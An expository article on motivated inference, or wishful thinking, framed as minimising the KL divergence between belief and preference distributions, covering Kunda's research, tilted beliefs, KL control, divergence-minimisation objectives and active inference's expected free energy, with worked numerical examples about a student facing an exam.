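# Motivated inference as minimising the divergence between preferences and beliefs

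## Motivated inference and the idea of a preference distribution

Motivated inference means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true. Psychologists mostly call it "motivated reasoning", and the everyday name for its simplest kind is wishful thinking. Some theories from statistics, neuroscience and economics describe wanting in the same mathematical terms as believing. In these theories, an agent has a belief distribution, which is the set of probabilities it uses to predict outcomes, and a preference distribution, which gives more probability to the outcomes it wants more. A single number, the divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are. An agent can reduce the divergence by acting on the world, which is pursuing a goal, or by revising what it expects, which looks a good deal like wishful thinking.

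### Kunda's definition and its limit

Most later work starts from the account of the psychologist Ziva Kunda. In *Hot Cognition*, Thagard and Kunda (1987) say that people make motivated inferences when their general motives or goals bias their conclusions. They also built a computer model of this, with a sample self called Sandra who drinks coffee and wants to be healthy. Before the program generalises from examples ("coffee drinkers get this disease"), it works out what the conclusion would mean for Sandra's goals. If the conclusion is good for her goals, the program searches memory for supporting cases and requires less evidence for the generalisation. If it is bad for them, the program searches for counterexamples and requires more evidence. The program never adopts a conclusion just because it is welcome, and it still accepts an unwelcome one when the evidence is overwhelming.

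In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) defined motivation as any wish, desire or preference about the outcome of a reasoning task. She separated the goal of being accurate, whatever the answer, from "directional" goals, where a person wants a particular answer. In her phrase, people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find support for it. Someone who wants to believe in their own academic success may recall more past successes than failures, and may work out a theory of why their personality suits study. They do not notice that their memory also holds evidence for the opposite conclusion.

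She acknowledged that her evidence varied in strength. In experiments she published in 1987, subjects read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who drank a lot of it were less convinced than women who drank little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risk as minor, so the result is hard to explain by what coffee drinkers already believed. Her finding that people think their own traits favour a happy marriage was weaker evidence, because she had not assigned the traits at random and people with different traits may have held different beliefs to begin with. *A New Look at Motivated Inference* (Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman, 1995) partly addressed this problem. Across three studies, participants tended to produce self-serving theories of success when their self-esteem was under pressure, but not when it wasn't.

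One experiment in Kunda's review comes closest to the mathematics below. In 1951 Marks asked children whether they expected to draw a picture card from a mixed pack. More of them said yes when a picture would win them a point than when it would lose them one. The children knew the proportion of pictures in each pack, and their guesses also followed it. Kunda pointed out that most experiments of this type did not measure probabilities directly, so desire may have changed whether people interpreted a 60% chance as "slightly likely" or "likely" without changing their estimate of 60%.

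### Why wants are supposed to be no evidence

All this counts as bias only relative to a standard, and the usual standard separates how likely an outcome is (its probability) from how much the agent wants it (its utility). The agent combines the two only when making a choice. In expected utility theory, as Ortega and Braun (2012) summarise it in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability, adds up the products for each option and takes the option with the highest total. Beliefs change only in response to evidence, by Bayes' rule, which Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, describe as the primary normative model of rational belief updating.

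Salamon (2024) says in *Believing In* that when you predict whether it will snow tomorrow, whether you want snow should not affect the probability you assign to it, provided that the outcome doesn't depend on your belief. Much of the essay concerns the other case, where people "believe in" a bakery or a friendship, meaning that they are putting effort into it. She wants to keep that attitude separate from prediction because both are useful and neither is a failed attempt at the other.

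In a reply beneath the essay, a reader suggested a mathematical way to draw the essay's distinction. The agent has two probability distributions, one that it predicts with and another that represents what it believes in, which gives high probabilities to desirable courses of events. The agent pursues a goal by bringing the two distributions together. The reader took this idea from active inference, the theory that perception and action both reduce a quantity called free energy, with goals written as prior probabilities.

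### From utility to a preference distribution

A student will sit an exam in a month and would much rather pass than fail. Based on her marks so far, she gives herself a 0.3 chance of passing and a 0.7 chance of failing. These probabilities are her belief distribution, p.

To turn "much rather" into probabilities, the theories usually take the exponential of each outcome's utility and rescale so that the results sum to one:

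g(x) = exp(u(x)) / Σ exp(u(y)), where the sum runs over all outcomes y.

The exponential turns differences in utility into ratios of probability. Adding the same constant to every utility therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, as it should, because utility has no natural zero. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) gives a deeper reason for using the exponential, based on a result from statistical physics. Among all distributions, it gives the largest sum of expected utility and uncertainty, so it favours good outcomes but is otherwise as uncertain as possible.

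Suppose the student's preference distribution assigns 0.9 to passing and 0.1 to failing. The ratio is nine to one, so she values a pass above a fail by ln 9, or about 2.2 units of utility. A gap of one unit would give 0.73 and 0.27. These probabilities measure how strongly she prefers passing to failing, in a form that can be compared with her beliefs. The 0.9 is not a forecast, and the 0.1 does not mean that she would like to fail one time in ten.

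### KL divergence

The number that compares the two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who published it in 1951. For distributions a and b over the same outcomes,

KL(a ‖ b) = Σ a(x) ln [a(x) / b(x)].

*Information Theory and Biased Beliefs* (Little, 2022) explains KL divergence in terms of surprise. If someone gave an outcome probability b(x), their surprise when it happens is ln(1/b(x)), which is zero for an outcome they were certain of and grows as b(x) falls. KL(a ‖ b) is the average extra surprise of someone who believes b when outcomes actually follow a, compared with someone who believes a. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

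For the student, the divergence from belief to preference is

KL(p ‖ g) = 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) = −0.33 + 1.36 = 1.03 nats.

Nearly all of this comes from failing, an outcome that she expects with probability 0.7 and that her preferences weight at only 0.1. The other way round,

KL(g ‖ p) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7) = 0.99 − 0.19 = 0.79 nats.

Little warns for this reason that KL divergence is not a true distance, since a distance would be the same in both directions. For example, if the student cared so much about passing that her preference distribution gave failure a probability of zero, the divergence from belief to preference would be infinite, because she expects something that her preferences exclude. In the opposite direction, it would be 1.20 nats. A theory in which agents minimise "the divergence" therefore has to specify the direction.

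Matching a preference distribution also differs from maximising expected utility. If the student becomes certain that she will pass, her belief still diverges from her preference distribution by 0.11 nats, because that distribution assigns a probability of 0.1 to failing. An expected-utility maximiser would regard certainty of a pass as the best case.

### Three ways to close the gap

The student can study for some weeks until her actual chance of passing is 0.6. She recognises this, and the divergence from belief to preference falls from 1.03 to 0.31 nats.

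She can also not study and come to believe, for no good reason, that she has a 0.6 chance of passing. The divergence again falls to 0.31 nats. KL divergence depends only on the two distributions being compared, so the student's actual chance of passing doesn't enter the calculation. To make the mathematics favour studying over daydreaming, we have to add something, such as a rule about how beliefs may change or a penalty for changing them without evidence. Kunda's subjects fall between the two cases, because they do have reasons for their beliefs but collected them through a biased search.

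The student can also reduce the gap by wanting the pass less. If she persuades herself that the exam hardly matters and her preference distribution flattens to 0.5 and 0.5, the gap shrinks to 0.08 nats, although neither her chances of passing nor her estimate of them has changed. This reduces the gap more than weeks of study would. Thagard and Kunda list "motivated changes of goals" among the forms of motivated inference, citing evidence that people come to regard a task as less important to them when others outperform them at it. Preferences can also rise towards expectations. Kunda reports a 1960 experiment in which McGuire persuaded subjects that certain events were likely, and they came to see those events as more desirable. She took the motive to be a wish for a pleasant future, but the experiment did not test how the change came about.

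### The tilted belief

Left to itself, the second method has no stopping point short of the preference distribution. The student would slide to 0.9 whatever her marks had been, and the children with the picture cards show that people are not like that. The simplest repair is to let the agent gain from a pleasant belief and pay for moving away from what the evidence supports. Let p be the belief that the evidence supports and q the belief that the agent ends up with. The agent then picks q to make the following as large as possible:

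Σ q(x) u(x) − λ KL(q ‖ p).

The first term is expected utility under the belief the agent adopts. The second is the penalty for distortion, and λ (lambda) sets its weight. *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (2012) uses the inverse, 1/λ, and describes it as a conversion factor between units of information and units of utility. So λ is the utility lost per nat of divergence.

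Finding the best q takes a few lines. The probabilities must sum to one, so add a multiplier μ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each q(x) to zero:

u(x) − λ [ln(q(x)/p(x)) + 1] − μ = 0.

Rearranged, ln(q(x)/p(x)) equals u(x)/λ plus a constant that is the same for every outcome. Taking exponentials and rescaling gives

q(x) = p(x) exp(u(x)/λ) / Z, with Z = Σ p(y) exp(u(y)/λ).

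This is the tilted belief, which is the evidence-supported belief multiplied by an exponential of utility and rescaled to sum to one. Ortega and Braun derive the same result, with β in place of 1/λ, from a few axioms about the cost of processing information.

The student's utility is now 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, which is only a change of units. She starts out believing she will pass with probability 0.3.

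| λ | Factor by which wanting multiplies the odds of a pass | Tilted belief in a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.22 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.76 |

At λ = 1, her best choice is a belief of 0.54, which gives an expected utility of 0.54 and a penalty of 0.12, for a net of 0.42. Keeping her honest belief of 0.3 carries no penalty and gives a net of 0.30. Complete confidence gives a utility of 1 but a penalty of 1.20, for a net of −0.20.

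The tilted belief and the preference distribution are easy to confuse because both contain an exponential of utility, but only the tilted belief also depends on p, the belief the student starts from. If she had no information and started from 0.5, a λ of about 0.46 would tilt her belief to 0.9, which matches her preference distribution. Starting from 0.3 with the same λ, she reaches only 0.79, because her tilted belief still depends on the evidence.

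The middle column of the table shows how wanting enters the calculation. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales. The tilt does the same with exp(u/λ) instead of the likelihood, so, as Little notes, wanting plays the role that evidence plays in an ordinary update. At λ = 1 the student reasons as though she had received news that was 2.72 times more likely if she is going to pass than if she is going to fail. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) builds its model of motivated reasoning on this idea. In the model, people update on both the real signal and an imaginary one that favours what they would like to be true. Giving the imaginary signal zero weight brings back Bayes' rule.

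Several related models change parts of this one. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) multiplies the Bayesian posterior by any positive, increasing function of utility, such as the exponential. *Coherent Distorted Beliefs* (2023) replaces KL divergence with a more general cost function and obtains a wider family of distortions. Hyland and Albarracin make a less obvious change by defining p as the belief held before the evidence came in. With a very large λ, their agent cannot change its mind, whereas the student, whose p already includes the evidence, becomes an ordinary Bayesian.

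The formula partly captures Kunda's limit. An outcome that the evidence rules out has p = 0, and its probability stays at zero however much the person wants it. When the evidence is less conclusive, the tilted belief still moves with it, as the children's guesses did. But Kunda's limit concerns justifications, which the formula doesn't represent. She describes a study by Omoto and Borgida in which White men who expected to date a White woman rated her no more favourably than men who expected only a brief meeting, although earlier studies of this kind had found a bias. The men knew little about her beyond her tastes in food, colours and the like, and Kunda's explanation was that this gave them nothing from which to build a case. The formula could reproduce this result only with a higher λ for thin material, and it doesn't explain why λ should rise.

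The derivation also doesn't require q to be a belief. Ortega and Braun read the same equation in two ways. In one, p is an agent's habitual way of choosing among actions, and q is how it chooses after weighing up the gains. As λ shrinks towards zero, the agent becomes perfectly rational and always takes the best action. In the other, p is a prediction, and q is that prediction distorted by what the observer stands to gain. In the same limit, the observer becomes what they call an "extremely optimistic observer", who believes only in the best possible outcome. The same algebra therefore describes a student who always picks the best way to revise and a student who is sure of passing without revising. When an expectation and a wish lie some distance apart, say 1.03 nats, theories of motivated inference differ on which of the two distributions may change and how. Some let only actions change,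 some write the preferences into the agent's prior beliefs, and some let the agent choose what to believe, subject to a penalty.

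## Acting to match a preference distribution while beliefs stay accurate

An agent that may change only its actions can want an outcome badly and still estimate honestly how likely it is. Anna Salamon defends this combination in *Believing In*. She compares predicting to betting on something the bettor can't influence, and "believing in" to backing a Kickstarter project, which helps bring the project about. For example, she "believes in" finishing a difficult email in three hours, the time it takes if there are no phone calls or new confusions, and she uses that figure to decide how much time to give each sentence. But she predicts that the email will take longer, perhaps ten hours.

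Her evidence that people can do both at once is informal. She reports learning to do so over about 20 hours of difficult games, trying her hardest to win while knowing she would probably lose, and she asked readers about their own experience. She also offers a test to separate "believing in" from deception. A chief executive who wants staff to work hard for a small company can mislead them about its prospects, or can commit to a plan and invite them to join. Deception stops working once listeners see how the executive came to say what they said, but a commitment should still persuade them. The test also works within one person. A student who believes for no good reason that she has a 0.6 chance of passing an exam will struggle to keep that belief once she sees that it came from a wish. Her aim of passing also came from a wish, but noticing this gives her no reason to drop it.

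David Hyland was the reader who answered the essay with the idea of two distributions. His idea fits Salamon's closely but imperfectly. She would presumably like the email to take five minutes, and a pure preference distribution would give the five-minute versions the most weight. She believes in three hours because effort put into that plan is worthwhile, so "believing in" depends on what is achievable as well as on what she wants. Control theory, which studies how best to steer a system such as a robot arm, already had a distribution that combines what is wanted with what is achievable.

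### KL control

The survey *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) traces this approach, called KL control, to Emanuel Todorov and Hilbert Kappen. Todorov starts from a system that moves from state to state with known probabilities when nobody interferes. A controller can replace these probabilities, and each state the system visits carries a penalty. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) points out that if replacing the probabilities carried no penalty, the controller would send the system straight to the state with the lowest penalty. The controller therefore minimises the sum of the state penalties and the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the uncontrolled ones.

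Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, showed that the total bill is itself a single KL divergence. Let x be a whole trajectory, p(x) its probability without control, q(x) its probability under control and R(x) the cost of the states along it. Then

KL(q ‖ p) + Σ q(x) R(x) = KL(q ‖ ψ), where ψ(x) = p(x) exp(−R(x)).

The controller minimises its cost by making q proportional to ψ, which is the formula for the tilted belief at λ = 1, with cost as negative utility. The minimum cost is −ln Z, where Z is the sum of ψ over all trajectories. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) gives Todorov's formula with a weight α on the state cost, which corresponds to 1/λ.

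Suppose the student has a 0.3 chance of passing if she carries on as usual, and assign a loss of 1 to failing and 0 to passing. Then ψ is 0.30 for a pass and 0.26 for a fail, which rescale to 0.54 and 0.46. Her total loss is 0.58, with 0.46 from the remaining risk of failure and 0.12 from the penalty for departing from her habits. If she changed nothing, it would be 0.70. When she tilted her belief, she talked herself into the same 0.54, with the same penalty of 0.12. Now 0.54 is her real chance of passing after she has studied, so her belief can match it and be accurate.

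Kappen and colleagues tried the method on a small planning problem. Four blocks are stacked at one of four positions around a ring, and the planner has to rebuild the tower two positions away by moving one block at a time to a neighbouring position. Without control, the blocks move at random. The solution gives equal probability to moving the first block left or right, since both routes are equally good. The plan then spreads the blocks out, one to a position, before stacking them again. Moves that are impossible without control, such as taking a block from an empty position, still have zero probability in the solution.

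The planner never needs a false belief about how blocks move, provided the controller can set all the probabilities itself. If some are left to chance, the same calculation treats good luck as something the agent can choose, an error known as optimistic inference.

The target ψ is only partly a preference distribution, because it also includes what would have happened anyway. Fully probabilistic design, a parallel tradition in control engineering, lets the designer write down the ideal distribution directly, without having to derive it from a utility function. In *Similarity-based transfer learning of decision policies* (2020), this ideal has one factor for how the system should behave and another for which actions the agent prefers, and the best policy brings the real behaviour of agent and system as close to the ideal as possible. *Towards Tsallis Fully Probabilistic Design* (2026) still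 describes the agent's aim in this form.

### Actual and target distributions

In Kappen's set-up the controller sees the state and knows how the system works, so it has nothing to infer through perception. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) adds perception. It divides the variables into inputs x, which the agent senses, and latents z, which are all the others. The latents include the agent's guesses about the world's hidden states and rules, and in some versions the agent's actions.

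The actual distribution, p_φ(x, z), describes how inputs and latents really occur together. The subscript φ (phi) stands for everything the agent can adjust directly, such as its beliefs and its way of choosing actions. The target distribution, τ(x, z), describes how the agent would have them occur. The agent adjusts φ to minimise

KL(p_φ(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z)).

The divergence has the same direction as the one that gave the student a gap of 1.03 nats, but the actual distribution replaces her belief on the left. When her belief was there, daydreaming closed the gap as well as studying did. Now each exam result is weighted by its actual probability. However, no agent can look up the actual distribution of its future, so Hafner and colleagues suggest that it plan with a learned model of the world or replay past experience. If that model is too optimistic, the agent will calculate a small divergence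 when the real one is large. The definition determines what counts as success, but the agent still needs some other reason to forecast accurately.

Perception and action reduce the same quantity by changing different variables. The agent can't change past inputs, so it can only respond to them by adjusting its beliefs about the latents, which is perception. It can change future inputs by acting. For example, the student uses her mock exam result to update her beliefs about her algebra, then practises algebra to change her next mark.

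The joint divergence splits into two parts. Write the actual distribution as p_φ(z) p_φ(x | z) and the target as τ(x) τ(z | x), take logarithms and regroup:

KL(p_φ(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z)) = E[KL(p_φ(x | z) ‖ τ(x))] − E[ln τ(z | x) − ln p_φ(z)],

where E is an average over the actual distribution. The first part is preference-seeking. It is small when the inputs the agent gets resemble the inputs it prefers. The second part is information-seeking, and compares how probable the latents are after seeing the inputs with how probable they were before. It has a minus sign in front, so informative inputs lower the divergence. Suppose the student thinks her weak topic is equally likely to be algebra or geometry. A mock exam that settles the question is worth ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on the second part, and rereading her notes is worth nothing. If the two do equally well on the first part, she should take the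 mock exam.

The information-seeking part appears only if the target links inputs to latents. If the target treats inputs and latents as independent, the agent can't learn about latents from its inputs and has no reason to explore for information. The objective can also be split with inputs and latents swapped, which puts preferences over latents in the first part. In the special case where the agent can't influence its inputs, this version reduces to variational free energy, the quantity minimised in ordinary approximate Bayesian inference.

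The paper is conceptual and has no experiments. It mainly shows that many existing machine learning objectives can be recovered by changing the latents and the target. The framework is so general that, as Hafner and colleagues acknowledge, any system that has settled into a stable pattern minimises the divergence from some target, because one can choose the pattern itself as the target. For example, a student who never studies and always fails fits the framework perfectly if her target is failure. So the framework can't be used to predict what people will do until someone specifies their targets independently of their behaviour. Hafner and colleagues suggest that intelligent agents may use especially rich models of the world as targets, but they leave testing this to future work.

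### Reaching the best outcome or matching the whole distribution

An agent that keeps its goals and predictions in separate distributions still needs a rule for choosing plans. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, distinguish two objectives it could use. Let p be the agent's prediction of the outcomes of a plan, and g its preference distribution, which they call the "desire distribution". With an evidence objective, the agent chooses the plan with the highest expected log preference, Σ p(x) ln g(x), and with a divergence objective, it chooses the plan with the lowest KL(p ‖ g).

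When g is an exponential of utility, ln g is utility minus a constant, so the evidence objective is ordinary expected utility. The divergence objective adds one thing to it:

KL(p ‖ g) = −Σ p(x) ln g(x) − H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x).

H(p) is the entropy of the predicted outcomes, a measure of how uncertain they are. An agent that minimises divergence therefore seeks good outcomes and also tries to keep many outcomes possible.

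Suppose someone's preference distribution gives 0.7 to a seaside holiday and 0.3 to a mountain holiday. A travel agent offers her either holiday for certain, or a lottery between them.

| Option | Expected log preference | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sea for certain | −0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 90% sea, 10% mountains | −0.44 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 70% sea, 30% mountains | −0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
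| 50% sea, 50% mountains | −0.78 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| The mountains for certain | −1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

Under the evidence objective, she chooses a guaranteed week by the sea because it has the highest expected log preference, −0.36. Under the divergence objective, she chooses the 70/30 lottery because it matches her preferences exactly. She would even choose a fair coin toss over the guaranteed week by the sea, although she prefers the sea. Her beliefs about the odds are accurate under both objectives.

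Millidge and colleagues illustrated the same contrast numerically. They took a desire distribution with two peaks and fitted a distribution of expected outcomes to it under each objective. The fitted distribution shrank to a sharp spike at the higher peak under the evidence objective, while under the divergence objective it reproduced both peaks almost exactly.

They argue that the entropy term explains curiosity. The entropy of an agent's observations is the sum of the information they carry about hidden states and the noise they would contain even if the agent knew those states. Raising entropy can therefore raise either information or noise, and the divergence objective doesn't distinguish between them. If two tests would give the student the same spread of marks, they have the same divergence, even if one reveals her weak topic and a teacher marks the other at random.

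Their other argument concerns people. In experiments where one option gives a reward 90% of the time and another 10%, many people choose the second option on about a tenth of the trials, which is called probability matching. Matching wins 82% of the time, compared with 90% for always choosing the first option. Millidge and colleagues say that minimising divergence produces exactly this behaviour, and that the extra exploration may make up for the lost rewards when the environment changes.

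This explanation works only for particular preferences. If people want to win, someone who minimises divergence will choose the better option 90% of the time only if her preference distribution gives winning a probability of exactly 0.82. If it gives winning a probability of 0.9 or more, she will choose the better option every time. Her preferences could instead be about the options themselves and happen to match their payoff rates, but then most of what needs explaining is why they match. Millidge and colleagues report no behavioural data of their own and call for experiments to test which objective people follow.

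### Whether matching is what wanting means

The holiday example looks odd because someone who prefers the sea to the mountains does not normally want a 30% chance of the mountains. The usual reply is that the preferences in the example are too flat. Hafner and colleagues and Millidge and colleagues point out that the two objectives agree in the limit where the preference distribution puts all its weight on one outcome.

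Suppose a patient's preference distribution gives 0.999 to recovery and 0.001 to lasting pain. A certain cure leaves a divergence of 0.001 nats. A treatment that causes lasting pain one time in a thousand leaves none, because its outcome probabilities match her preferences exactly, so a patient who minimises divergence chooses it over the certain cure. Lowering the probability her preferences give to pain makes this mistake smaller, but she stops making it only when that probability is zero. Every treatment with any risk of pain then has infinite divergence, so minimising divergence no longer favours a small risk over a large one.

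A better defence of matching treats 0.7 and 0.3 as the proportions in which a person wants the two outcomes over repeated choices. Someone who takes a holiday every year may want about seven in ten holidays to be by the sea, and would be less satisfied if all ten were. Matching describes this preference for a mixture well, but it describes the patient badly because she has no wish for any mixture of recovery and pain.

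Hafner and colleagues also defend the entropy term as a form of caution. An agent's model is always somewhat wrong, and an agent that keeps its options open loses less when the model fails. They add that every system has a distribution of states, but not every system has a utility function for which it behaves optimally. Caution is a good reason for an agent to keep its options open while it is uncertain, but it doesn't explain why an agent should turn down a good outcome that it has correctly judged to be certain.

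The framework can also recover expected utility if the target includes the agent's own predicted distribution over outcomes, p(x). If the target is p(x) exp(u(x)), then p cancels and only expected utility remains. But the target then changes whenever the agent's plan changes, so it no longer represents a fixed set of preferences. Active inference is similar in that its score for plans, expected free energy, omits the input entropy term that Hafner and colleagues keep.

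The divergence objective is therefore a weaker general account of wanting than the evidence objective, though it suits preferences about mixtures. The case for keeping beliefs accurate doesn't depend on choosing between them, because an agent with either objective can leave its predictions unchanged and change only its actions.

### One target for predicting and wanting

Hafner and colleagues' own use of the target τ threatens the separation more seriously. Under the heading "Models as Preferences", they treat τ as both the model the agent uses to interpret its inputs and a description of what it prefers. An agent that interprets its inputs this way can easily fall into wishful thinking.

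Suppose the student believes there is a 0.3 chance that she is well prepared. She would like to be, and her target assigns this a probability of 0.9. She then gets a mock exam mark that is twice as likely if she is well prepared as if she isn't. If she updates from 0.3 using Bayes' rule, she reaches 0.46. If she uses her target as the prior instead, she reaches 0.95. She applies Bayes' rule correctly in the second case too, but she starts from what she wants to be true.

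Using the target to forecast is just as bad, because if the student assumes that her exam result will follow her target, she calculates a divergence of zero and has no reason to study. Hafner and colleagues warn that an agent able to influence future inputs should not assume they already follow the target, because it would then have no need to intervene.

Their remedy for wishful perception is to build the target from two factors, a model of the world and an exponential of reward, exp(r(x)), that depends only on the inputs. Once the student has seen her mark, the reward factor is the same whether she is well prepared or not. It cancels when she applies Bayes' rule, and she arrives at the honest 0.46. Millidge and colleagues do the same with an accurate model m(x, z) and a separate preference distribution g(x). With q(z | x) for the agent's belief about the latents and p(x) for the actual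 distribution of inputs, the divergence becomes

E[KL(q(z | x) ‖ m(x, z))] + KL(p(x) ‖ g(x)).

The agent's beliefs about hidden states appear only in the first part and its preferences only in the second, so it cannot improve its score by bending its beliefs toward its preferences. For inputs that have already arrived, Millidge and colleagues make g flat, because they see little use in preferences about a past that can't be changed.

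This protects beliefs from preferences, but it can let forecasts change the preferences. Suppose the model in the target predicts a pass with probability 0.3 and the reward factor favours a pass by nine to one. Multiplying and rescaling these gives a pass probability of 0.79, so the student aims for 0.79 instead of 0.9. If her model gave a pass a probability of only 0.01, she would aim for 0.08. This happens when the forecast in the target stays the same whatever she plans to do. If she updates it for each plan she considers, the forecast cancels out and she maximises expected utility. Hafner and colleagues describe a similar drawback in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning methods, where building the dynamics of the environment into the target gives up direct control over which inputs the agent prefers.

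The other remedy is to use two complete models. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which Hyland recommended in his reply, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) propose an objective based on the divergence between an accurate model of the future and one biased towards what the agent desires. Of these proposals, this is the closest to Hyland's two distributions. The first model is accurate because the designer decides that it will learn from evidence alone and that preferences will enter only the other. An engineer can enforce that rule in a machine, but whether people's minds follow it is an empirical question, and Kunda's coffee drinkers, who doubted an article because its conclusion was unwelcome, are evidence that they sometimes don't. Hyland has since loosened the rule. In the model he published with Albarracin, beliefs and preferences remain distinct but influence each other, and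 the agent has preferences about what it believes.

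## Active inference: preferences written as prior beliefs

Proponents of active inference describe it as having no separate preference distribution. In this theory, led by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, an agent has prior beliefs about where it will end up and acts to make them come true. Friston and colleagues wrote in 2015 that preferred outcomes, such as arriving at one's destination, are "outcomes one expects, a priori, to be realized through behavior". Parr, Pezzulo and Friston wrote in a 2022 textbook that this "replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief". Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, quote both passages and dispute them. If the passages are literally true, every agent with a goal holds an optimistic belief, and wishful thinking is part of how action works.

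### Why a goal might be an expectation

An animal survives only while its temperature, blood sugar and hydration stay within narrow limits. It therefore spends nearly all its life within them, so a model that predicts its sensations well must assign a high probability to the sensations it has there. Overheating is improbable under such a model, and so surprising in the technical sense, and the animal can reduce the surprise by moving into the shade. A firm expectation of being at about 37°C thus has the same effect on behaviour as a preference for that temperature.

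This could also explain where preferences come from. The usual theories say people choose the most valuable outcomes but define value by what people choose, which *The hierarchically mechanistic mind* (2019) criticises as circular. Survival is a source of preferences that doesn't depend on observing choices. It explains preferences about body temperature well but preferences about exams less well, since staying alive doesn't settle how much probability a student should give to passing.

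Kaplan and Friston (2018), in *Planning and navigation as active inference*, reason that an agent which minimises surprise should choose plans that minimise the surprise it expects. Expected surprise is a measure of uncertainty, so the agent should also seek information. A single principle then covers perception, goals and curiosity, whereas many other theories add curiosity as a separate bonus. Plans also become beliefs in Friston, Rosch and colleagues' *Deep temporal models and active inference* (2018), where an agent gives a higher prior probability to plans with lower expected free energy and then tends to do what it predicts it will do.

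### Variational free energy

Variational free energy scores a belief about something hidden, given something observed. Let s be the hidden state, o the observation, p(s) the prior and q(s) the belief the agent adopts. Then

F = KL(q(s) ‖ p(s)) − E[ln p(o | s)],

where E is an average over q. The KL divergence is the complexity of the belief, or how far it has moved from the prior. The other term is its accuracy, or how well it accounts for the observation.

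In the mock exam example, the student's mark might have a probability of 0.8 if she is well prepared and 0.4 if she isn't. If she keeps her belief that she is well prepared at 0.3, F is 0.71 nats. If she updates it to 0.46 by Bayes' rule, F reaches its minimum of 0.65, which equals the surprise of the mark itself, −ln 0.52. If she jumps to 0.9 because she would like to be well prepared, F rises to 1.09.

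So minimising variational free energy penalises wishful thinking as long as the prior leaves out her hopes. If she includes them in the prior, the same calculation gives 0.95, as it did earlier. Active inference also builds preferences into the model. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) write in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* that the theory requires a model biased towards favourable observations, and that the agent need not aim for an accurate picture of the world.

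### Expected free energy

An agent can't compute F for a future observation because it hasn't made the observation yet. Active inference scores plans with a different quantity, expected free energy. Let π be a plan, q(o | π) the outcomes the agent predicts under it and g(o) its preference distribution. Then

G(π) = KL(q(o | π) ‖ g(o)) + E[H(p(o | s))].

The first term, called risk, is the KL divergence from predicted to preferred outcomes, which was 1.03 nats for the student. The second term, ambiguity, is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state.

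The same score has another form. Risk is again −E[ln g(o)] minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, and the noise in that entropy cancels the ambiguity. This leaves

G(π) = −E[ln g(o)] − E[KL(q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π))].

E[ln g(o)] is the plan's pragmatic value, which is high when the agent expects outcomes it prefers. The expected KL divergence is the plan's epistemic value, the amount the agent expects to learn. A good plan has a low G, and raising either value lowers G.

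Suppose again that the student's weak topic is equally likely to be algebra or geometry. If she spends the month on algebra, she will pass with probability 0.8 if algebra is the weak topic and 0.4 if it is geometry. If she divides her time between the two, she will pass with probability 0.62 in either case. Her preference distribution still assigns probability 0.9 to passing.

| | Algebra only | Both topics |
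|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Risk | 0.311 | 0.276 |
| Ambiguity | 0.587 | 0.664 |
| Pragmatic value | −0.984 | −0.940 |
| Epistemic value | 0.086 | 0 |
| Expected free energy | 0.898 | 0.940 |

She chooses to study only algebra, although dividing her time would give her a better chance of passing. Her exam result will then be a clue to which topic was weak, and the clue is worth 0.086 nats. Her choice may be sensible if she has more exams to come. If this is her last one, the clue is useless to her, but the score is the same.

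The result also depends on how strongly she prefers a pass. If her preference distribution gave a pass a probability of 0.99, she would choose, by a narrow margin, to divide her time. Expected free energy combines information and preference with a fixed relative weight, and the theory doesn't determine what that weight should be.

Counting ambiguity partly fixes the holiday example, in which a traveller chose a 70/30 lottery over a guaranteed week by the sea. If her model treats the draw as noise, the lottery's ambiguity and total are both 0.61, so she takes the guaranteed week, whose total is lower, at 0.36. But if her model treats the result of the draw as a hidden fact that she will discover, the ambiguity is zero and she chooses the lottery again. Her choice therefore depends on how her model describes the same holidays.

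### Where expected free energy comes from

Supporters often justify expected free energy on grounds of consistency. They argue that an agent that minimises free energy must expect to keep doing so, because otherwise it would choose plans that don't. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge and colleagues accept that this argument requires some measure of future free energy but deny that expected free energy is the obvious one.

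They carry the variational formula forward with as few changes as possible. Let g(o, s) be a version of the agent's model that is biased towards preferred outcomes. Their "free energy of the future" and the standard expected free energy are

FEF = E[ln q(s | o) − ln g(o, s)] and EFE = E[ln q(s | π) − ln g(o, s)].

The only difference is that FEF contains the belief the agent will hold after observing the outcome, as variational free energy does, and EFE contains the belief it holds before. FEF splits into complexity and accuracy, like the original:

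FEF = E[KL(q(s | o) ‖ q(s | π))] − E[ln g(o | s)].

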